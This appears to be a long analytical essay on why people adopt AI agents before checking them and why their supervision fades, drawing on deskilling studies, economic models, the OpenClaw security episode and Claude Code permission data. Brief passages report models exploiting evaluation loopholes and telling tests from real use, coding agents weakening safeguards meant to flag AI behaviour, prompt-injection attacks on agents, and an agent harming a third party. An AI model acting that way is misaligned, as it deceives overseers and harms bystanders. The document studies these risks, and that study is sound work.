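Giving up an AI tool is also harder if people can no longer do the work themselves. The most discussed field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinicians' reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help detect adenomas. The researchers looked only at procedures done without the AI. In the three months before its introduction, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

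The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the finding a "contested first signal" of deskilling and notes that research on earlier technologies mostly points the other way. In aviation, which it considers the best-established precedent, automation left pilots' manual skills mostly intact but weakened their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next.

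Experiments give more control but cover shorter periods. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles, with AI help available for part of the time. Participants asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone than those who hadn't. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, which would explain some of the difference. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites a review by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The review reports that in several studies, people performed better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, after they lost access.

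People who start work with AI may never acquire the underlying skills. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI assistance understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. They also did not finish significantly faster. In interviews for *Resume-ing Control* (2026), some junior recruiters feared they could not do parts of their job without AI. This evidence makes some loss of skill plausible, but nobody has shown how large or lasting it is across ordinary jobs.

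A worker who loses a skill bears only part of the cost. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, builds an economic model around that point. It tracks a person's or organisation's adaptive capacity, *z*, which runs from 0 to 1 and represents the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. People maintain this capacity through exploration, *s*, which includes diagnosing problems and trying solutions for themselves. When an AI tool simply supplies answers, more AI use, *a*, means less exploration. With the values that Battu chose for illustration, *s* = 0.85 − 0.6*a*, and capacity changes at the rate

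4*sz*²(1 − *z*) − (1 − *s*)*z*

The first term is the capacity that exploration builds, and the second is the capacity that fades without it. Because the first term contains *z*², people with little capacity rebuild it slowly. In this equation, someone who begins with high capacity settles at about 0.95 with no AI use and about 0.71 at half the maximum use. Above 58% of the maximum, exploration builds capacity more slowly than it fades, so capacity falls towards zero.

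If capacity falls far enough, stopping AI use does not restore it, and the person or organisation needs deliberate retraining. With these values, that happens only when capacity drops below about 0.05, after almost all of it has gone. Battu did not estimate the values from data, so the model shows that permanent loss is possible without showing that it is likely.

The model also implies that people use more AI than is best for society. Each user weighs the current benefit of AI against the future value of their own skill. That skill is worth more to society than to the user, because a skilled person also teaches colleagues and can help others when conditions change. At the level of use that is best for the user, using slightly less AI would reduce current output by about as much as the retained skill is worth to them. Because the skill is worth more than that to society, society would be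 better off if they used slightly less.

This conclusion depends on the assumptions that AI replaces exploration and that users undervalue the skill they keep. A tool that asks for the user's own diagnosis first, or offers competing explanations to test, might increase exploration. In that case, the same reasoning implies that private users would adopt too little AI. Battu proposes testing the model with an experiment in which groups reach the same level of AI use by different routes and then face unfamiliar problems without AI. If the route made no difference to their performance, the model would be unnecessary.

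### When faster progress favours waiting

Greater capability increases the benefits lost by waiting, but it can also increase the harm from mistakes. In the opening example, the gain from the tool grew fourfold. If the more capable tool also has access to four times as many accounts, and the harm a review would prevent grows fourfold as well, the decision does not change. In some economic models, faster growth can even justify slower adoption.

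Delay can also do less harm than the lost gain suggests, because people switch to other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. These figures measure computer use, not the value of the research, which may have fallen more. Still, a worker waiting for approval of one tool can often use another in the meantime, as the University of California's staff could when assessors advised against a transcription tool.

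Compounding gains in AI capability also improve the tools for assessing risk. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If automated review shortened a four-month assessment to one month, a company that releases every two months could finish the assessment before its next release. But the review would have missed the other roughly two-thirds of those bugs, and people or tools must still fix the faults it finds. Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and Anthropic reports that patching them is now the slow step.

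Some kinds of checking are getting harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. AI that does the checking also needs supervision. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Better checking tools can therefore shorten reviews of ordinary code more than reviews of AI agents.

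A tool that improves quickly may also be worth waiting for. Suppose that installing a tool costs a firm 4% of a year's output, that the current version adds 5%, and that a version adding 20% will arrive in six months. If the firm can keep its set-up when it upgrades, starting now gains 2.5% of a year's output. If it has to install everything again, it pays an extra 4% to gain 2.5% and would do better to wait. But if each version lasts six months, waiting stops making sense once a version adds more than 8% to output, because it then repays its installation cost before the next one arrives.

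## Why do people use an AI tool before checking it?

A person has a selfish reason to use a tool when its benefit to them exceeds the part of the expected harm that they would bear themselves. Let *b* be the user's daily benefit, *p* the chance of a serious accident on any one day, *H* the total harm the accident would do, and *s* the share of that harm that falls on the user. A purely self-interested user adopts the tool if

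*b* > *s* × *p* × *H*

If nobody else benefits, the tool is worth using for everyone taken together only if *b* > *p* × *H*.

Suppose a tool saves a worker $20 worth of time a day, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it leaks data at a total cost of $500,000. The expected harm is $50 a day. If the worker bears 2% of it, perhaps through the risk of losing their job, their share is $1. The worker gains $19 a day, while everyone together, including the worker, loses $30.

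With these numbers, the worker would keep using the tool until the daily chance of a leak rose above 1 in 500. For everyone together, the tool stops being worthwhile at 1 in 25,000. Between those two figures, a worker acting in their own interest would use the tool even though the group would be better off without it.

Most of the benefit of checking the tool also goes to people other than the worker. Suppose a day of checking costs the worker $300 of time and would halve the chance of a leak. That would prevent $25 of expected harm a day, enough to cover the $300 in 12 days. But the worker would save only 50 cents a day, so they would need 600 days to recover the $300.

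The example leaves out some things that would narrow the gap. Clients and colleagues may benefit from faster work, and if those benefits exceed $30 a day, early use is right for everyone. Most people also want to avoid harming a client, and not only because of what they would lose themselves, which has the same effect as a larger *s*. Still, the inequality helps explain why so many surveyed workers use AI tools their employers have not approved.

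### When ignoring security advice makes sense

Checking can also be a poor use of time even when nobody else is at risk. Herley (2009) argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that it is often rational to ignore security advice. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, usually every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. If a precaution lowers the yearly chance of an attack by Δ*p* and a victim loses *H* in an attack, the precaution is worthwhile only if the effort it takes each year is worth less than Δ*p* × *H*.

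Very little advice passes that test. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses 10 hours, the average user loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day. Advice that takes longer than one second a day to follow wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, applied the test to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. He used an estimate that 0.37% of users fell for it each year. If each victim spent 10 hours recovering, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long. If all 180 million American adults online did this, and their time was valued at twice the minimum wage, the inspection would cost $15.9 billion a year, compared with $96 million for the victims' lost time. Direct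 financial losses added about $60 million, or 33 cents per user, and banks usually refunded those.

Herley made a similar argument about browser warnings that a website's security certificate is invalid. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. Most phishing sites had no certificate and so triggered no warning, while legitimate sites often triggered one because their certificates had expired. People who clicked through were therefore responding sensibly to repeated false alarms.

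There are several objections to this argument:

- **The attack rate may depend on the advice.** Herley took the number of victims from a world in which some people were already careful. If everybody stopped checking, phishing might pay better and attract more criminals, so 2.22 minutes is not a secure upper limit on what checking could save.
- **An average can miss rare disasters.** Ten hours was an assumption about a typical victim. A few very large losses could raise the average a lot, and short or incomplete records are likely to miss them.
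- **Users may be right by accident.** Herley concluded that users understood the risks better than the experts did. But he also complained that nobody knew how many accounts were compromised because of weak passwords, and users had no better data than he did. Ignoring advice can be the cheaper choice without anyone having worked out that it is.
- **Other people's losses may be larger.** His sums cover users' time and the money stolen from accounts. An agent with access to a mailbox also puts the owner's correspondents at risk.

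Herley did not think all security advice was bad, and he noted that he was not encouraging anyone to ignore it. He wanted experts to measure how often attacks succeed, rank their advice by importance and withdraw any that was no longer useful.

His test can also favour caution. Suppose it takes three hours to set up an AI agent safely, and this prevents an accident that has a 5% chance of happening each year and would make the user lose 60 hours. The expected saving is three hours a year, so the user makes up the set-up time in the first year and gains after that. Unlike inspecting web addresses, this precaution is mostly a one-off. But with a new agent, nobody knows whether the yearly chance is 5% or 0.05%, and at 0.05% it would take a century to make up the set-up time.

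### Putting the check off until tomorrow

Some people intend to check a tool but never do. Economists explain this by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits. A simple model multiplies the weight of later ones by a factor β, which is less than 1. In *Working over Time* (2015), Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had students choose how much tedious work to do on different dates. When the day arrived, the students chose to do less than they had planned. The paper estimates β at about 0.9.

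Even a bias that small can delay a valuable precaution indefinitely. Suppose restricting an agent's access takes 60 minutes and saves an expected one minute a day. Over a year it saves about six hours, so it is clearly worth doing. But the user compares doing it today, which takes 60 minutes, with doing it tomorrow, which feels like 54 minutes plus 0.9 of a minute for the extra day of risk. Waiting seems to save about five minutes. The user faces the same comparison the next day and may put the job off again, without ever deciding against it.

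A user who foresees this might do the check at once. So would a user whose expected loss from each day of delay was at least about seven minutes. The benefit of using the agent arrives almost immediately, so present bias delays the check much more than it delays adoption.

Present bias would explain why people leave a tool on its original settings after learning that those settings are risky, but so would a belief that the risk is tiny. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by letting users secure the tool today, commit to doing it next week, or do neither. Present-biased users would often choose next week, while users who thought the precaution pointless would choose neither.

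### Liking a tool and underrating its risk

Users also have to estimate a tool's risks and benefits, and their feelings about the tool can distort both estimates. The affect heuristic is the tendency to judge something by whether one likes it. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low.

In an experiment reported in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson asked students to rate the risks and benefits of various activities and technologies. Some students had to answer under time pressure. The students generally gave lower risk ratings to whatever they considered more beneficial, and this pattern was stronger under time pressure, as one would expect if people rely more on feeling when they have less time to think.

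In another experiment, students read a short description of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each description made either the benefit or the risk sound high or low. The students tended to change their rating of the other quality too. For example, reading that a technology was very useful tended to make it seem safer, although the description included no information about safety.

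It can be reasonable to assume that a useful product is probably safe. A medicine that doctors have prescribed for years has been through a lot of testing, and it would probably have left the market if it were dangerous. The assumption is much weaker for software that came out last month. With AI agents, the more useful product can be the less safe one, because the access that makes agents useful also makes them risky. The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes such systems "more fun and interesting" and also more dangerous.

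The result from Finucane and colleagues suggests that a good demonstration of a product could make people less worried about it, even if they learn nothing about its safety. But the study measured ratings on a questionnaire, so it does not show how often the heuristic changes a decision to adopt a product.

### Misjudging the benefit

People can also be wrong about the benefit, even after using a tool for weeks. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by about 20%. But they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

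That slowdown result is now out of date. One participant warned in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that citing it even three months later would be a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. The participant had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits an estimated 4% less. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both included the possibility of no effect.

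METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, though METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred some of them. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The data therefore left out the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say by how much. Agents have improved considerably since then.

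A separate survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April how much AI helped them. The median respondent said it made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median increase was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording. The gap makes sense because people use a fast tool for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who builds an interactive chart in an hour instead of a day has nominally saved seven hours, but has gained little if the chart was not worth making.

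METR doubts that even the lower figures are accurate. Its own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR looked at public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. The sample was also unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

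By 2026 most of these users were probably getting a real benefit, so overestimating it would not by itself make adoption a mistake. The error matters when the benefit and the risk are close in size. For example, a worker who believes a tool saves $20 a day, when it saves $5, will accept a personal risk of $10 a day and end up worse off.

Users also care about more than saving time. One developer in METR's second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Someone may reasonably prefer the easier way of working even if it is no faster.

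### OpenClaw's first weeks

OpenClaw is a good test of these explanations because hundreds of thousands of people took an interest in it within months, and researchers could observe part of what happened from outside. It is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can read and write files, run commands, handle email and calendars, and install add-ons called "skills" that strangers have written.

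The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, and it drew wider attention in late January 2026 after a post on the site Hacker News, according to *Agents Unleashed*. Its name changed from Clawdbot to Moltbot on January 27, when Anthropic raised a trademark concern, and to OpenClaw by the end of that week. The code-sharing site GitHub lets people bookmark a project with a star, whether or not they install it. OpenClaw collected more than 85,000 stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026), and had more than 370,000 by August.

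Internet scans by the company Censys are a better sign of actual use. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that visible installations grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. On January 31, Censys found 21,639 installations whose control page anyone on the internet could reach, although OpenClaw's documentation recommended a protected connection for remote use.

Other counts from the same months are much lower because they measure different things:

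| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys, January 31 | Control pages reachable from the internet | 21,639 |
| OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* | Exposed installations that leaked sensitive data | Over 1,800 |
| MITRE (2026), January 25 | Exposed control pages that one researcher had identified | Hundreds |

Most of the pages that Censys found were easier to attack than a private installation, but they still required an access token, a kind of password. The OECD figure comes from an AI-generated entry in its incident database, so it deserves less weight than the Censys scan. MITRE, an American non-profit that studies security, described a finding from before most of the week's growth.

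Censys may also have missed many installations, because it searched for page titles containing the agent's two earlier names and could not detect machines behind a protective relay service. No one knows how many people ran OpenClaw privately, so the scan cannot show what share of users exposed their agent.

Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, attributes the exposure to convenience. That is plausible, since an open page lets the owner reach the agent from anywhere without further set-up. But a scan shows only that a page is open, not why, and some owners may not have known that theirs was. Censys says OpenClaw accepted only local connections by default, while one Reddit user complained that it came open to the internet.

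### Warnings, fixes and bans

Outsiders found problems quickly once OpenClaw became popular. MITRE lists four investigations dated between January 25 and February 3, which covered exposed control pages, a harmful add-on, a malicious link and hidden instructions on a web page. Palo Alto Networks published its warning on January 29, while OpenClaw was going viral. Anyone who installed OpenClaw in February could have read about serious risks beforehand, but they would have had to search for the information.

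The developers also responded quickly, fixing the flaw behind the malicious link in a version numbered for January 29 and more than 40 other weaknesses in a mid-February release. But a fix protects only the people who install it. Particle.news' *OpenClaw’s Viral Rise Collides With Security Reality as SecureClaw Debuts* reports that after those fixes were out, researchers still saw attackers exploiting older versions and badly configured installations.

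Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0* counts 106 releases in 230 days, or about one every two days. If each update took five minutes, installing them all would have taken almost nine hours. By Herley's argument, a user who skips most updates may be acting sensibly, at least until one of them fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that convenience and easy set-up had driven the adoption of agents such as OpenClaw, although running them safely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration. They reported that by May 2026 the public record listed more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, including five critical and 41 high-severity ones. That total partly reflects how many people were looking for vulnerabilities. They also tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, and found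 that several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities.

China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about OpenClaw, and six government bodies, including American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, published joint guidance that urged careful adoption of AI agents in general. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes both warnings and explains why they might not help ordinary users. Some people cannot follow the jargon well enough to see that they are at risk. Others understand the danger but cannot find clear instructions, or lack the skill to follow the ones they find. The security company CertiK, in its *OpenClaw Security Report*, advised non-technical users to wait for a more mature version.

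Wired reported in February 2026 that Meta and several other technology companies had restricted the use of OpenClaw over security fears. The private-benefit inequality predicts that employers will be more cautious than their staff, because a leaked customer database harms the company far more than the employee who wanted help with their email. But banning the agent from work computers does not stop anyone from running it at home, and a security executive interviewed by Fortune saw little chance of suppressing users' curiosity.

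### What users wrote about OpenClaw

In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what Reddit users said about the agent OpenClaw. They collected 1.1 million posts and comments from January 31 to April 26, 2026, and used a language model to pick out first-hand accounts of using it. The model then labelled what each writer cared about, such as dependability, cost or privacy, and whether the agent had supported or undermined it. This left 73,093 posts, 44,767 of which also described a result.

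| What the post was mainly about | Posts | Share in which the agent supported what the writer cared about |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Whether the agent did the task well | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and computing resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Ma and colleagues put a post in the last row's category only if it reported harm or clearly anticipated it, so a low score was almost guaranteed. Most of the writers were describing access they had granted and had not yet suffered any damage, so the row doesn't show that OpenClaw harmed nine in ten users. The share of posts in each category is more informative. Among posts that described a result, the main result was risk in only 2.3% and how well the agent had done its task in 42%.

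That fits the idea that benefits are more noticeable than risks, but it does not prove that users neglected the risks. People may post about a finished task because it is more interesting than a sensible security setting. Some writers were clearly cautious. One was afraid to connect the agent to company data, and another ran it on a rented server so it could not reach personal files.

Ma and colleagues also found that users mostly set the agent's access when they installed it, and seldom during a task, so they made the decision when they had the least experience with the agent. Some users revisited the decision later, but often to give the agent more access. One was trying to get their agent a phone number and a debit card. When OpenClaw didn't work well enough for users, they usually kept using it but switched to another model or gave it easier tasks.

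The finding about installation rests on much less evidence than the table. It comes from a close reading of 240 excerpts, of which only 40 were from posts about access and privacy. The larger numbers have limits too:

- People who post on Reddit about a new agent are early enthusiasts, and one talkative user could account for many posts.
- Anyone who read the warnings and decided against OpenClaw is mostly missing, as are victims who never noticed a leak.
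- The model's labels were less reliable for rare categories, and risk exposure was one of the smaller ones.
- The posts record what users said, and Ma and colleagues had no way to check it against what their agents had done.

Harm to people other than the user is especially likely to go unrecorded. *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly removed another customer from a waiting list in August. The user might well have considered the task a success.

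### Which explanation fits OpenClaw

Externalities explain less here than in the workplace. Many OpenClaw users had connected their own accounts and paid for the AI model themselves, so a leak could cost them money. Self-interest should have made them careful, because much of the harm would fall on them. Lack of technical skill cannot be the whole explanation either, because Krebs on Security (2026) describes such agents as popular with developers and IT workers.

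The effort of taking precautions probably explains more. Installing the agent was easy and made it useful the same day, while securing it took expertise and regular updates for a benefit that most users would never notice. Herley's argument and present bias would both explain why people skip that work, and the affect heuristic would make skipping it feel safe. The evidence from OpenClaw cannot separate these three explanations, because nobody randomly gave some users a clearer warning or safer default settings.

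Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and an independent foundation took over OpenClaw with OpenAI's support. In September, about ten months after the first release, the project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, which had confirmed 24 vulnerabilities. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that two were high-severity, none were critical, and the developers had fixed all those they could act on.

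OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August. It simplified installation and rebuilt the browser interface, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). New users can start talking to the agent sooner and leave the complicated settings for later, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026). The release also made some precautions almost effortless. TechSpot reports that it keeps passwords out of the chat history, shows where an add-on comes from before the user installs it, and cancels a one-time approval if the automated task later changes.

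OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates untrusted code from the rest of the computer, is still off by default. Users can start using the agent without it, and those who want the protection have to turn it on themselves. By November OpenClaw was courting large companies, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). Those companies can pay specialists to do the configuration that individual users tend to put off.

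## Why does supervision weaken while a tool keeps working?

A user who installs an agent without checking it, as many did with OpenClaw, can still limit any damage by watching what it does. But people tend to watch a machine less closely the longer it works without trouble. Psychologists and sociologists described this long before AI agents existed and found two mechanisms, which call for different remedies.

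### Not looking, and looking but accepting

*Automation complacency* is a fall in attention to a machine that has proved reliable. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on it and found that it occurs when people's other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. It affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it. Parasuraman and Manzey also reviewed automation bias, a related problem in which people overlook a fault because an automated aid did not flag it, or follow the aid's advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias.

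Suppose a developer is answering messages while an agent tidies files in another window. The agent has made 200 permission requests today, all harmless. The developer clicks "Allow" on the next one without reading it, and the agent deletes the wrong folder. The developer never judged the deletion to be an acceptable risk, because they didn't notice it.

In *normalization of deviance*, a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), people do notice a problem but come to accept it. Her book is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings closed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets, two to a joint. On several earlier flights, hot gas had got past the first seal, which the design did not allow for. The second seal held each time, and NASA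 waived its requirements so the shuttle could keep flying with some erosion of the seals, as Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* describes. Engineers investigated the damage and made repairs. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F, but they lacked the data to prove that the cold was dangerous. Under pressure from NASA, their managers overruled them, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. Years of safe returns had in effect shifted the burden of proof from NASA, which no longer had to show that the damaged seals were safe, to the engineers, who had to show that they weren't.

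More attention would probably not have saved Challenger, since NASA already kept good records of its anomalies and studied them. It lacked a fixed limit that a run of successes could not move. Vaughan told Retro Report that the "normalization of deviance" at NASA "was not individuals getting used to something" and that the organisation had supported it. People often use the phrase to mean only growing used to danger, which leaves out the organisation's role.

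Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, judged NASA's managers more harshly, comparing their reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next" (Motherboard, *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*). Vaughan rejected the comparison. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her argument that nobody was knowingly gambling, because engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced people that the shuttle was safe.

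If managers had gambled knowingly, replacing them might have solved the problem. NASA moved some managers out of the shuttle programme after 1986, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam struck the wing, a kind of damage that NASA had generally come to regard as harmless. This gives Vaughan's account some support, though two accidents are too few to settle the matter.

### From the shuttle to AI agents

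In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI. He argued that companies trust the output of language models even though the models do not follow instructions consistently, particularly when an attacker has planted text for them to read. More and more products let that output trigger actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies relax their checks or drop human oversight. In a passage quoted in Willison's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Rehberger writes that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

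Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agreed, and asked whether anyone would care about such attacks until one had caused serious economic harm and made headlines. A month later, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, he predicted a "Challenger disaster" in coding agent security within a year. His worst case was hidden text that takes over an agent and copies itself into software packages that other people install. He admitted that he had made a similar prediction every six months and had been wrong every time.

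Those failed predictions are some evidence that the danger was smaller or slower to arrive than he had thought. But someone who repeatedly predicts a rare event within six months will usually be wrong, even if they have its probability right. If the yearly chance were 20%, about nine out of ten of those predictions would fail.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* (2026), Willison reports that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even in software that other people will depend on. He compares this to using software from another team at a large company, which he would not read line by line either. But he points out that Claude Code, unlike a human team, has no reputation to lose. He sees "an element of the normalization of deviance" in his growing trust, because each success makes him more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

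His case has features of both mechanisms. He reads less because the agent has been reliable, as in complacency, but he knows he is lowering his standard and feels guilty about it. Vaughan's theory is about organisations, so it would fit better if a company saw its agents exceed their permissions several times, found no damage, and rewrote its rules to allow it.

### What users of a coding agent do

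Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve its actions one at a time, but they could turn on automatic approval of everything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

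More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's instructions), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

These figures compare people at different levels of experience, and the heaviest users are unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have wanted more automation from the beginning. Some of the increase may also come from users finding a setting they would have preferred on the first day.

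Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains more direct evidence of inattention. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that anyone was careless. If 99 out of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret, because people reject even safe plans when they prefer another approach.

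To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic also ran the same commands through a separate program that automatically decides whether an action may go ahead, which blocked 937 of them (89%).

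The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect from complacency. But if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than declining attention. The testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the beginning, so fading attention can explain only a small part of the failure. The rest must have another cause, such as prompts that people find hard to understand or never take seriously.

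Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, from August 14, for new sessions on most individual and small-team plans. The company therefore had a reason to choose a comparison in which manual approval looked bad. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands in their own work, though it is good evidence that a person clicking "Allow" may not have understood the request.

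Data from real sessions gives some support to the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users had chosen their own settings and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference does not show that the check prevented harm. But some harmful actions evidently got through manual approval.

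Many users had also made lasting decisions to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that prompt fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

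These rules are closer to normalization of deviance than an unread prompt is, because the user has deliberately set a new standard for every later command. If a team shares its settings, new colleagues may inherit the exception without knowing that anyone chose it.

The study suggests that if the automatic check handled most actions, a person watching for anything it missed would add very little. The check let through 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only 6 of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems. Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that people will find this hard to do well when they are busy with other work and used to a check that is nearly always right.

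### How much a clean record proves

Relaxing supervision after a run of successes can be reasonable. Someone who has seen an agent format a thousand files correctly has learnt something about how well it formats files, but it is a mistake to infer more than those successes show.

If an incident has the same probability, *p*, on every use, the chance of *n* uses in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 uses, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A higher rate would produce at least one incident more than 95% of the time, so 1,000 uses without an incident rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is close to 3/*n*.

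In a firm where 500 people each approve 50 actions a day, an incident rate of 0.3% would mean 75 incidents among 25,000 daily approvals. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but one employee's 1,000 clean approvals cannot show that it is.

Ruling out a rate of one incident a day across the firm would require about 75,000 approvals without an incident. A single employee would need 1,500 working days, or about six years, to make that many, while the whole firm would need three days. An organisation can therefore learn about rare failures much faster than any of its members, but only if it pools their records and notices the incidents.

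Noticing every incident is hard. A program crash is obvious at once, but a leak can stay hidden for months. If people notice only one incident in ten, 1,000 uses with no observed incident rule out only incident rates above about 3%.

A long record can also contain little evidence about the actions that matter. If only ten of the thousand approvals were for deleting files, and all ten went well, the failure rate for deletions could still be as high as 26%. (With so few cases, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than 3/*n*.) After 990 successful reads, a user has good reason to trust the agent to read files, but those reads are not evidence about deletions.

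The shuttle shows how little a short record can prove. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. Even if the engineers were right, there was about a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all be safe, so those flights were almost no help in deciding between the two estimates. NASA's own records of damaged seals were better evidence.

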